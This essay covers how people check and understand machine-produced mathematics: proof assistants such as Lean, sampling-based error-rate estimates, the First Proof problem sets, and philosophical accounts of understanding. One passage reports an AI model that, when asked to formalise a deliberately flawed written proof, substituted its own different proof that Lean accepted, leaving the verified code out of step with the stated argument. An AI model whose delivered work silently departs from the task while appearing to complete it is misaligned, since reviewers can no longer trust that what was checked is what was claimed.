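# Checking Correctness and Gaining Understanding as Aims of Human Study of Machine-Produced Knowledge

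## Machine-produced results and the limits of human study

Computer systems now produce mathematical proofs, predicted molecular structures, programs and candidate drugs faster than specialists can read them. People therefore have to choose which results to study closely, and for what purpose. One aim is to find out whether results are correct, or how often they are wrong. Another is for people to understand why a result holds and be able to explain it to others. In mathematics, careful reading long served both aims, and the two have separated most visibly there during 2026.

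A number theorist who receives a machine-written proof might be asked either to check whether it is correct or to learn it well enough to teach it.

Checking a proof's correctness produces a verdict that other people can use without repeating the work. The job ends when the expert has either found a fatal error or ruled one out by a method the field accepts. If a tool can rule out fatal errors, the expert need not read the proof at all. Understanding a proof requires a change in the expert, which the expert cannot pass on to a colleague in one word. It is also harder to say when this work is finished. Students ask why the argument takes this route and not a shorter one, what fails without a certain assumption, and whether the technique works on other problems. A person can answer some of these questions long before the rest.

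The mathematician Rubinstein has worked on both checking and explaining a proof found with AI. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was released as computer code, with about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Five days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that by 21 November he had run four separate machine checks on the original code at the University of Waterloo, all without errors. He was also writing a guide to the proof, with help from several AI models. The 22 November version, a working draft of 265 pages, derives the hypothesis from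 one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further assumptions in classical language, none of which it proves outright.

Alpöge was open about how much he had yet to understand. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

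Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, point out that someone can verify each step of a proof, be sure of the result, and still not see why it is true. Someone can also be able to teach a proof that is flawed. Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's last theorem in a series of lectures in 1993, which ended in applause. A reviewer then found a significant flaw, which took Wiles another year to repair, as Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* recounts.

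### Proof assistants and formalisation

Rubinstein's one-day verdict depended on a proof assistant, software that checks every logical step of a proof written in its own formal language. It is a conventional program and uses no AI, as a mathematician explains in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*. The best-known example is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. Formalising a proof means translating it, including its definitions, into such a language until the software accepts it.

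The claim that the sum of two even numbers is even gives a simple example of the translation. The formal statement might be: for all integers *m* and *n*, if there is an integer *a* with *m* = 2*a* and an integer *b* with *n* = 2*b*, then there is an integer *c* with *m* + *n* = 2*c*. The formal proof sets *c* = *a* + *b* and cites the rule of arithmetic that turns 2*a* + 2*b* into 2(*a* + *b*). A small core program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems, and rejects the proof if any step does not.

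A formal proof usually runs longer than the one on paper because it includes steps that human authors leave to the reader. Mathematicians call the ratio of the two lengths the de Bruijn factor. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) explains the term and offers a guess that the factor is very large in theoretical computer science. For years the extra length made formalisation a job for teams of volunteers. At one workshop on the prime number theorem, a result about a century old, participants spent five eight-hour days formalising the remaining pieces, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). The definitions and minor results go into a shared library, Mathlib, where later authors can reuse them.

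The trouble was worthwhile because human checking had already reached its limits. Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculation. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for years but could not certify all of it, and Hales looked for a way to have a computer do it.

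AI models now write much of the formal code. In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to the company, as reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, finding the solution took its model about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

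A fault in the checker is the less worrying reason to doubt its verdict. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages and that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. The short version of the Riemann proof passed checks by six kernels.

A mismatch between the formal statement and the claim people had in mind is harder to exclude. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, separate the claim an author makes, the artefact a tool runs, and the verdict the tool returns. A sound proof assistant secures the step from artefact to verdict, but not the step from claim to artefact. Eigner and colleagues list errors from a study of AI translations into Lean by Bastounis and colleagues, including a formal estimate that used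 *m* + 5 derivatives where the text had *m* + 4. Lean also assigns the value 0 to the greatest lower bound of an empty set by convention, so a quantity that does not exist can look well defined. Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can always tell when a translation is unfaithful, so a person has to settle some cases.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has turned these worries into four questions for any AI-generated Lean proof, which Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? The Riemann proof did well on the first question because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted before anyone had a proof. Other theorems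 will not always have such a statement. The four questions do not cover whether a person can follow the argument. In a joint statement reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on all four and left mathematicians to explain its new ideas in later work.

### Why output outgrows expert time

A machine-produced result is one whose decisive content came from a computer system, even if people chose the question or wrote up the answer. It may be a proof, a program, a proposed drug or the predicted shape of a protein. What counts as correct depends on the kind of result. A proof is correct if its steps follow, and a predicted shape is correct if it matches the real protein to within some tolerance. A program has to do what its users need, which passing a set of tests does not guarantee, and a drug has to help patients without doing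 them too much harm. Computers can check a proof and sometimes a program, but checking a predicted shape or a drug requires a laboratory or a clinic. This is one reason why the difference between checking correctness and gaining understanding is so clear in mathematics.

Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, distinguishes between specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures from amino acid sequences, and general-purpose models, which are given an open problem and work out for themselves how to solve it. His example of a general-purpose model is Claude, which took a few hours to solve a combinatorics problem that had occupied the computer scientist Donald Knuth for several weeks. Both kinds of system can give people an answer without an explanation of why it is correct.

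Human contribution to these results varies considerably. Alpöge guided Claude for months. By contrast, a single agent answering a single prompt produced nearly every result in the collection of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

Those manuscripts fall into 372 groups of results, and the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. If each group counts as one result, the total is about 1,100 hours, which would take one copy of the model about 46 days and a hundred copies about eleven hours. (The three-hour average may exclude failed attempts; OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems.) Once a company has trained a model, each further copy needs hardware and electricity and is as capable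 as the others from the start. An Indian news site cited in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* (Rai, 2026) reported that OpenAI ran more than 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem.

*Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* (Bañuelos, 2026) reports that Constantin Kogler, a researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and a colleague spent ten days, at full speed, understanding and rewriting one proof that an OpenAI model had found. At that pace, a pair would need about ten years without a day off to work through the 372 groups. A hundred pairs could do it in roughly forty days, but those two hundred people would have to know the relevant parts of some seventeen branches of mathematics and drop all other work. Universities cannot quickly train more such people, since training a researcher takes most of a decade. Kogler's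 ten days are a single case and include writing a paper, so the estimate could be several times too high or too low. However, it would have to be about eighty times too high for one pair to keep up with a single copy of the model.

A single result can also be too long for one person to read. Alpöge said that the written versions of his work with Claude came to more than 250,000 pages, which would take over thirteen years to read at fifty pages a day. Sometimes policy makes the shortage of readers worse. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that on 26 October OpenAI announced a proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, and gave its 1,147 pages to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing them. Presumably, more than five people could read the proof if it were published.

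The number of expert hours is nearly fixed in the short run, but the amount experts can study in an hour is not. Machines can shorten proofs as well as lengthen them. The rewriting of the Riemann proof, for example, cut its length by a factor of more than two hundred. AI models also helped Rubinstein draft his guide. It is uncertain how much of the shortfall such help can make up, because the models speed up writing as well as reading.

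### Choosing what to study

Deep study is close work by a qualified person on one result, for long enough to judge it or understand why it holds. Kogler's ten days were deep study. Compiling someone's Lean files and reading the outcome is a useful check, but it is not deep study. When most results cannot receive deep study, triage is the rule, written or unwritten, that decides which ones do.

Mathematicians currently seem to choose which results to check by fame. Dozens of people had compiled the Riemann proof within about a day of its release. Eight days before that release, Buzzard had noted that nobody had yet run the equivalent tests on many of OpenAI's October results, which had been public for more than a month. Researchers in a field could instead check a random sample, which would let them estimate how many results in the whole collection are wrong. Or they could follow Heidari and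 Mohseni, who would put first the findings whose failure would be harmful or hard to reverse, those that many other findings depend on, and those that influence what people decide to pursue.

A good rule for choosing which results to study extends the benefits of checking much further than those of understanding. If experts check fifty results drawn at random from a few hundred, the error rate in the sample is evidence about the error rate in the rest. If they come to understand the same fifty, they may recognise some of the ideas elsewhere, but that is not enough to understand why the other results hold. Proof assistants widen the difference, since they can check thousands of results without adding to anyone's understanding of any of them.

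A modest amount of well-aimed study, supported by machine checks, could therefore keep a field's error rate low while its output multiplies. Meanwhile, the field's understood share, the fraction of all results in use that are verified and that at least some living people understand, would fall towards zero. Heidari and Mohseni expect such a fall wherever AI output grows faster than people can absorb it.

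Others doubt that the reliability would last. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that a theorem earns belief only after people have read it, criticised it, generalised it and absorbed it into their working culture. They expect a flood of unexamined manuscripts to overwhelm the limited human attention that separates signal from noise. Three days after the date on their preprint, 18 November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in 17 million lines that no person had read through. People can evidently come to believe a result without that process, at least for a famous problem with a well-vetted formal statement and many volunteers. Most machine-produced results have none of those advantages, and it is unclear whether triage can keep them reliable while the share that anyone understands collapses.

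## What an estimated error rate says

To tell whether triage keeps a field's results reliable, people need some measure of how often those results are wrong. An error rate is the share of a defined body of results that are wrong by a stated standard. Estimating it requires deciding which results to include, what counts as wrong, and how to choose the results that experts will check.

The body of work needs to be identified by date as well as name, because its contents can change. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release four days after it appeared, and noted that three proofs had already been withdrawn. Eigner and colleagues give 719, and the withdrawals may explain the difference.

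The standard for calling a proof wrong matters more. A strict reader might call it wrong if any step fails, and a lenient reader only if nobody can repair the argument. Leech and colleagues mention 14 further proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for new mathematics. All 14 were probably wrong by the strict standard, and none by the lenient one.

In a random sample, every result in the body is equally likely to be given to the experts. If the experts instead pick results that look interesting or suspicious, the share of errors they find may differ greatly from the share in the rest.

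### Estimating the rate from a sample

Suppose that experts check *n* results drawn at random from a large body and find no errors. If a share *p* of the body is wrong, each draw has a probability of 1 − *p* of being correct, and the probability that all *n* are correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the error rate, the less likely a clean sample becomes. By the usual convention, the highest rate that the sample leaves plausible is the one at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

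(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Thirty clean checks put the error rate below about 10%, 300 below about 1%, and 3,000 below about 0.1%.

The "95% confidence" that statisticians attach to such a bound describes the method, not the probability that this particular body's error rate is within the bound. If the true rate were 1% or more, fewer than one in twenty samples of 300 would show no errors.

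The equation does not include the number of results in the body, which matters little unless experts check a large share of them. To rule out an error rate of 1%, they need 299 clean checks if the body holds ten million results and 294 if it holds ten thousand. For the 372 groups of results in OpenAI's release, 196 clean checks would be enough to rule out four or more errors, a rate of about 1.1% or more.

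This is why sampling is attractive when there is more output than experts have time to check. At Kogler's pace of ten days per proof, a pair would need a little over eight years to check 300 proofs, and a hundred pairs would need a month. These times would be the same whether the body held ten thousand proofs or ten million.

Most samples will contain errors. If experts find three errors in 300 results, the best estimate of the rate is 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. If the true rate were at the lower end, a sample of 300 would contain three or more errors only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, three or fewer would be equally rare. Checking more results narrows the interval slowly. Thirty errors in 3,000 results would still leave a range from about 0.7% to 1.4%. These figures assume that an expert who studies a wrong result notices the error.

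The arithmetic is the same in fields without proof assistants, but each check takes more work and its result is less clear. For example, when a model proposes a list of crystals, a chemist may be able to tell from an entry alone that the compound is already known or implausible. But to find out whether a plausible compound exists, someone has to try to make it, and the attempt can fail because either the prediction or the recipe was wrong. Whoever estimates the error rate has to decide beforehand how to count failed attempts.

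### A rate for many results and a verdict on one

Suppose the error rate of a large collection of theorems is estimated from a random sample to be 1%. A mathematician who wants to use one unchecked theorem from the collection learns only that theorems in it are usually right. That may be enough for choosing which of many ideas to try first, but it is less reassuring to someone about to spend a year building on the theorem.

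The risk also grows when results depend on one another. If a proof uses fifty earlier results, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that all fifty are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Leech and colleagues describe one such dependency in OpenAI's release, where a 62-page proof relies on two new and unconfirmed results from the same release. The proof is about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions.

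An overall error rate can also hide differences between fields. If 90% of the results belong to fields where the systems never err, an overall rate of 1% means one in ten of the remaining results is wrong. To detect this, the experts would have to sample each field separately, and the 3/*n* bound would then apply to each field's own *n*.

Measuring an error rate does little to lower it. If 100 of 10,000 results are wrong, a random sample of 300 would turn up about three of the errors, and correcting them would bring the rate down from 1% to 0.97%. People who want fewer errors should send experts to the results most likely to contain them. Eigner and colleagues propose directing human attention to claims on which different tools disagree, or which software split into two readings because the wording was ambiguous. If the proposal works, dividing the errors found by the number of checks will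 overstate the error rate for the whole body of results, because the experts will have checked the results most likely to be wrong.

The measured rate has an effect when someone later acts on it. For example, a journal might reject a whole batch, or a company might change the system that produced the batch.

### First Proof

Error rates for machine-written mathematics mostly come from small sets of problems that people chose. The best-known set is First Proof, which eleven mathematicians launched in February 2026. Each of its ten questions arose in the research of a team member, who had solved it with a proof of about five pages or less and kept the answer off the internet (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). The team tested the questions on Google's Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The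 results are mixed*, reports that AI systems could produce a confident proof for every problem, but only those for the ninth and tenth were correct.

If the ten proofs had been a random sample, two successes would put the error rate anywhere between 44% and 97%. An interval that wide rules out little beyond the possibility that the systems were nearly always right.

Even that interval is doubtful, because the proofs were not a random sample. The team tried roughly twenty questions on AI systems before settling on ten, and kept only those with a one-page statement and a short human proof. Their published comments are also about the best answer the systems gave to each question. Two in ten is therefore the share of questions that got at least one good answer. The share of good answers among all attempts may well have been lower. On the ninth question, for example, some other runs reached the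 opposite, incorrect conclusion. Abouzaid and colleagues did not regard the set as a benchmark, partly because it was too small. They note that a typical mathematician might create and answer only a few such questions a year.

The count of two also depends on how strictly the answers are judged. On the fifth question, the best answers stated the result essentially correctly and followed the same earlier paper as the human proof, but sketched or garbled some of the details. On the eighth, the mistakes could be repaired, but only with long calculations. The best answer to the tenth question improved on the organiser's own but did not cite an earlier paper that contains its main idea.

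Correct entries from outside the team were harder to count. OpenAI's chief scientist said that six of the company's ten solutions had a high chance of being correct, but Howlett reports that mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that for some problems people had picked the best of a few attempts. The Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences later put the combined score of all the AI systems at six or more out of ten, but said that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet.

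The organisers set an explicit standard for the second batch of problems, in June 2026. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that about thirty referees graded 39 solutions from four AI systems without knowing which system had produced which. They graded each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions or deserving rejection. The top two grades counted as a pass, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Referees gave the most weight to correctness. One solution passed although parts of it followed a mathematician's earlier paper line by line without citing it, which would probably have led a journal to reject a human submission immediately.

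These problems were not a random sample either. The people who wrote them first tried them on several AI models, which solved none of the ten in the final set. Leaving out problems that current models can solve makes the error rate higher than it would be on the questions mathematicians ask day to day.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the five systems scored nine, seven, four, three and zero out of ten in the third batch, in October. The system that scored three declined to answer five of the problems and got two of the other five wrong. It therefore failed to solve 70% of the problems, but only 40% of the answers it gave were wrong, and the 40% is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to trust its output. If the problems had been a random sample, even the top score would be consistent with an error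 rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

### A random sample without expert verdicts

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, did sample at random. They collected conjectures from mathematics papers posted since February 2026 and used language models to remove those that were not really open, which left 1,924. They then drew 200 papers at random from those with at least one remaining conjecture, and one conjecture at random from each, so that a few papers full of conjectures would not dominate the sample. OpenAI's models had up to three attempts at each conjecture and produced 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs.

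A new instance of the model that wrote each answer reviewed it, and 84% of the 125 answers passed. With a sample of this size, the 16% that failed could reflect an underlying rate of roughly 10% to 24%. This rejection rate may differ from the error rate, because the reviewer may miss the same errors as the instance that wrote the answer, or object to sound arguments. Jenne and colleagues left expert verification outside the scope of their study, so the error rate of the 125 answers is still unknown. Choosing results at random removes selection bias, but the accuracy of the estimate still depends on the accuracy of the verdicts.

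Some of the counterexamples also show why the standard has to include what people meant. The models refuted one conjecture with the trivial group, which has a single element, and another with a single-vertex graph. These examples may contradict the conjectures as written, but the mathematicians who proposed the conjectures probably didn't mean to cover such cases. A reviewer who checks only the logic would count both answers as correct.

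### Errors that readers report

The three withdrawals and 14 repairs between OpenAI's October release and 10 October look like another source for an error rate. Dividing all 17 by the 372 groups of results gives 4.6%, and counting only the withdrawals gives 0.8%.

Neither figure is an error rate, because nobody recorded how many proofs people had read closely enough to find a mistake. The 17 faulty proofs would be half of those studied if readers had got through only 34 in those four days, but less than 5% if they had studied them all. Readers also chose what to read, presumably starting with famous problems and their own specialities. A count like this gives a minimum for the number of faulty proofs at release, and the count can rise simply because more people are looking.

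Even a modest random sample would be more informative. If specialists had studied 60 groups chosen at random and found no errors, they could have put the error rate below 5%. The estimate would apply to the results OpenAI published, not to everything its model wrote, because the company released results on fewer than a tenth of the problems it posed.

### When a machine checks every step

Complete machine checking is the limiting case of checking a sample. A proof assistant checks every step of every proof it receives, so there is no sampling error and no confidence interval. Unless the checker has bugs, the error rate among the formal theorems is zero. People still have to check whether each formal theorem matches what its author meant, and whether the machine-checked proof is the one in the published paper.

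A formal theorem can be correct and still not be the one that was intended. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that mistakenly writes "prime" for "odd" when translating "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into Lean. The altered statement is also true, so Lean would accept a proof of it. In another of the paper's examples, a theorem about a number that does not exist compiles because of Lean's convention for empty sets.

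Such mismatches can affect a large share of a project. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined one of the books. Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of its target statements, but he could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Lean had accepted the code, and Meta had also checked the translations for faithfulness, though mainly with other AI systems. His finding covers only one book, so it does not give a rate for all 26, but it shows that the same statements can have an error rate of zero by Lean's standard and 100% by a reader's.

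The checked proof can differ from the published one even when the formal statement is right. Usually, an AI system receives a formal statement and a written proof, then revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this process rewards the system for following the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this with a short proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. Their written proof deliberately used the false factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. The model instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², so Lean accepted the code even though the written proof was wrong.

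The team, led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, found similar differences between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One is in an estimate that bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation and its first *m* derivatives using derivatives of the equation's input. The paper's estimate uses *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean version needs *m* + 5 and therefore proves a weaker result. The numbers differ because the two arguments use different infinite series. The terms shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency in the paper's series and like the inverse fourth power in Lean's.

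The other difference is in how the effect of pressure is bounded, in a part of the proof that shows two solutions must be the same. The paper bounds this effect using a local measure of the size of the difference between the two solutions. The Lean bound also involves how steeply that difference varies in space, and it comes from a different argument, so the two bounds are hard to compare.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean's verdict gives no assurance that the written proof is right, and that the proof needs the same peer review as any other. They do not claim that it is wrong. Hansen himself thinks that the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, Hindustan Times reports, and OpenAI says that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. No one knows how common such differences are. The team deliberately looked for them and described two, and comparing the texts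 by hand was slow and delicate.

The two remaining tasks require very different work from people. Comparing a formal statement with the intended one can be quick. One paper in OpenAI's October release, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, runs to 199 pages, but its formal statement takes nine lines and uses a definition already in Mathlib. About 42% of the release, or roughly 156 groups of results, came with complete Lean proofs. Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones. A few specialists could probably check a random sample in days, or longer where a statement depends on definitions the AI system wrote.

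Comparing the arguments takes much longer, because someone has to follow both. Eigner and colleagues note that an author needs this comparison to know whether the written derivation is right, but not to know whether the result is true. The same goes for readers. A mathematician who wants to use the Navier–Stokes theorem can rely on the formal statement, but one who reads the paper to learn why the theorem holds is reading an argument that differs, at least in places, from the one Lean verified.

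## What it is to understand a result

To understand a result, such as a theorem, is to grasp why it holds as well as whether it is true. A person shows this understanding by explaining the result, questioning it and using its ideas on new problems. Philosophers disagree about several parts of this definition, including whether understanding is a kind of knowledge and whether one person can give it to another by telling them.

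The word "understand" also has looser uses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes understanding *that* something is so, as when John understands that he has to meet someone at two o'clock, from understanding *why* it is so. A person can also understand a whole subject, such as number theory. For a single theorem, the relevant kind is understanding why it is true.

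### Knowing the reason without understanding it

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard describes a father whose house burns down. A fire officer tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire, and he tells his young son when the boy asks. The boy has good reason to trust his father, who is right, so he seems to know why the house burned down. But he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Pritchard concludes that the boy knows why the house burned down but does not understand why.

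Adults are often in the same position. In *The Key Characteristics of Understanding and the Nature of its Value*, Gordon (2008) mentions a friend, a sound engineer, who knows that an isolating transformer takes in and gives out 240 volts, and that its safe side has a floating earth. The friend admits that he does not understand why this is a good thing.

Not everyone accepts Pritchard's verdict on the boy. One could reply that he understands a little, since he can now rule out lightning, or that he hardly knows the reason if he cannot connect wires with flames. On either reply, his knowledge and his understanding are equally limited. Either way, he can do very little with what his father told him. He could not say what would have prevented the fire, or whether the house next door is at risk.

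### Hills's abilities and two proofs of one theorem

The philosopher Alison Hills has spelled out what the boy lacks. She lists six abilities that a person who understands why something is so will have in the right circumstances. The theorem that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² can illustrate all six. For example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, which is 3².

One proof uses induction, which means showing that a statement is true for 1 and that whenever it is true for one number, it is true for the next. For *n* = 1, the sum is 1, which is 1². Now suppose that the first *k* odd numbers add up to *k*². The next odd number is 2*k* + 1, and adding it gives *k*² + 2*k* + 1 = (*k* + 1)². So the statement is also true for *k* + 1, and therefore for every *n*.

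Another proof uses a picture:

```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

The grid contains one 1, three 2s, five 3s and seven 4s. Each of these odd numbers is the number of cells in the L-shaped border that turns one square into the next. A border around a square of side *k* has *k* cells along one side, *k* along another and one in the corner, which makes 2*k* + 1. The first *n* odd numbers therefore add up to the number of cells in a square of side *n*.

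Suppose Ada has checked only the induction and Ben has seen how the borders fit together. The least demanding ability Hills describes is following someone else's explanation, and Ada could probably follow the picture if Ben talked her through it. Hills also requires the person to explain the result in their own words. Ben can say that each odd number wraps around the existing square, while Ada can only go through the algebra again.

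A person who understands a result should also be able to get from the reason to the conclusion and from the conclusion back to the reason. If someone tells Ben that successive borders contain 1, 3, 5 and 7 cells, he can conclude that their total is a square number. If someone asks him why the totals are always squares, he can think of the borders himself.

Hills's two remaining abilities are doing the same things in similar cases, such as the sum of the first *n* even numbers. A rectangle one cell high and two cells wide contains 2 cells, and the successive borders that enlarge it contain 4, 6, 8 and so on. Each resulting rectangle is one cell wider than it is high, so Ben can work out that the sum is *n*(*n* + 1). Given only that formula, he could also find the rectangles that explain it. Ada can prove the formula by induction, but only if someone gives it to her first.

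The difference depends partly on the reader. The 2*k* + 1 in the algebra is the border, made up of two sides and a corner, and Ada would understand the theorem from her own proof if she noticed this. Someone else might memorise the picture without understanding the theorem. Counting the explanatory proofs in a field would therefore be a poor way to measure how much of it people understand.

### Whether understanding is a kind of knowledge

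Jonathan Kvanvig thinks that understanding and knowledge are different states. In his view, understanding depends on seeing how the items in a body of information fit together. Gordon reports Kvanvig's example of a reader who learns from a book how the Comanche came to dominate the southern plains of North America. The reader's beliefs are all true, and he can answer any relevant question. Hills adapted the example to a class whose history textbooks are all badly wrong except one, which a pupil receives by luck. According to Hills, the pupil does not know what the book taught her, because she could so easily have learned falsehoods. Yet she grasps the explanation as well as anyone with a reliable book.

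Sliwa, in *Understanding and Knowing* (2015), argues that a person understands why something is so if and only if she knows why. It sounds contradictory to say that Maria understands why the bridge fell but does not know why it fell, yet this should sound natural if people could understand without knowing, as Hills believes. Sliwa also points out that people often get good evidence by luck. A detective may notice the decisive clue only because a spider walks over it, but she still knows who committed the crime. Sliwa would say the same of a reader who happened to pick up the one accurate source.

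A mathematician might be in the pupil's position if she opened a folder of machine-written proofs and happened to start with the only sound one. If she would have spotted the errors in the others, her success owes little to luck, and she both knows the theorem and understands the proof. If she would have accepted the faulty proofs just as readily, it is doubtful that she knows the theorem. But she is also poor at questioning proofs, and being able to question a proof is part of understanding it. The mathematical example therefore supports a sharp separation between knowledge and understanding less than the historical one does.

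Kareem Khalifa, whose view is close to Sliwa's, holds that the abilities involved in understanding why are just the reliable abilities involved in knowing a correct explanation. On this view, the boy in the house fire knows too little of the explanation. If someone taught him how current heats a wire and how heat ignites wood, he would gain Hills's abilities along with that knowledge.

Catherine Elgin departs further from the idea that understanding is knowledge, because she thinks people can understand something through claims that are not strictly true. For example, physicists explain the pressure of a gas with a model in which the molecules take up no room and do not attract one another. Real molecules take up room and attract one another, but the model still helps people see why pressure rises with temperature.

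A coherent story is not enough for understanding, however. Gordon imagines visiting her friend Lewis, finding him out, and explaining his absence by a doctor's appointment. If he had no appointment, she only thinks she understands why he is out, no matter how well her beliefs about him fit together. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, likewise argues that understanding requires truth and that people can be mistaken about whether they understand. Elgin's view can allow for this if the falsehoods it permits are harmless simplifications, whereas in Gordon's example the whole explanation is false.

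### Whether telling can pass understanding on

People gain much of their knowledge by believing what others tell them. Heidari and Mohseni hold that understanding is different, because inquirers must grasp the matter themselves. Kenneth Boyd argues that people can pass on understanding by telling in easy cases, where the listener can grasp the explanation with little effort. For example, an adult who hears that faulty wiring caused a fire usually understands at once. Federica Malfatti, whose work Heidari and Mohseni also cite, emphasises the role of teaching.

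These views differ less than they seem to. Ben could give Ada his understanding of the odd numbers in one sentence, but that sentence would not help a child who had never learned about square numbers. Whether Ben has passed on his understanding or only helped Ada build her own is partly a question of wording. Everyone can accept that what listeners gain depends on what they already know, and that a listener who simply takes Ben's word for it gains no more than the boy in the house fire did.

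### Thurston on what proofs are for

The best-known case for understanding in mathematics is an essay by the geometer William Thurston. He wrote it in answer to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had warned against speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote the essay often forget this context.

Thurston (1994), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, asks how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He rejects the question of how they prove theorems because asking it assumes that there is one settled practice of proof and that progress consists of proving theorems. His main evidence is the reaction when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a massive computation to prove the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Thurston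 thought that few mathematicians doubted the theorem, and that the controversy arose because they still wanted to understand the proof.

He then considers how people understand mathematics, using the derivative from school calculus as an example. One can think of it as the slope of a tangent, as a speed, as the best straight-line approximation to a curve near a point, or in several other ways. A mathematician learns each one separately and then has to reconcile it with the others. Writing them as precise definitions begins to erase the differences between them. A formal text can therefore be logically complete and still leave out much of what its author understands.

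This makes understanding hard to communicate. Thurston says that within a specialism, one person can often explain the proof of an important theorem to another in minutes, but a talk on the same proof takes an hour, and a paper takes hours or days to read. In conversation people can draw, gesture and ask about the part that puzzles them, while in a paper the author translates ideas into symbols and the reader translates them back. Outside the specialism, even a talk may not convey the proof. When Thurston explained one of his own proofs at a workshop in 1980, some parts took two minutes with topologists and an hour with analysts, and other parts the reverse.

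Thurston next asks what makes mathematics reliable. As a graduate student, he was suspicious when people cited theorems whose proofs they had not read. But when he asked, they could usually explain the proof or send him to someone who could. He concluded that mathematical knowledge is held mainly by a community of people, with documents in support, and that its reliability comes more from people thinking critically about ideas than from formal checking. He considered formal proofs out of reach for the time being but expected that interactive programs would soon help people write them, as they now do. The large machine-checked proofs of 2026 also show that formal checking can now provide more of that reliability than he foresaw.

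Finally, Thurston compares two episodes from his career. In the theory of foliations, which studies ways of slicing a space into layers, he quickly proved several major theorems and published them in a terse, conventional style. Within a couple of years mathematicians were leaving the field, and some advised students not to enter it. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he concentrated on explaining his way of thinking. He sent lecture notes to about 1,200 people and was slow to publish proofs, which left other people room to find their own, and that field flourished. He decided that mathematicians needed his way of thinking most. He writes that even if one person could prove every theorem ahead of a group, the theorems would be "wasted if nobody else learns them".

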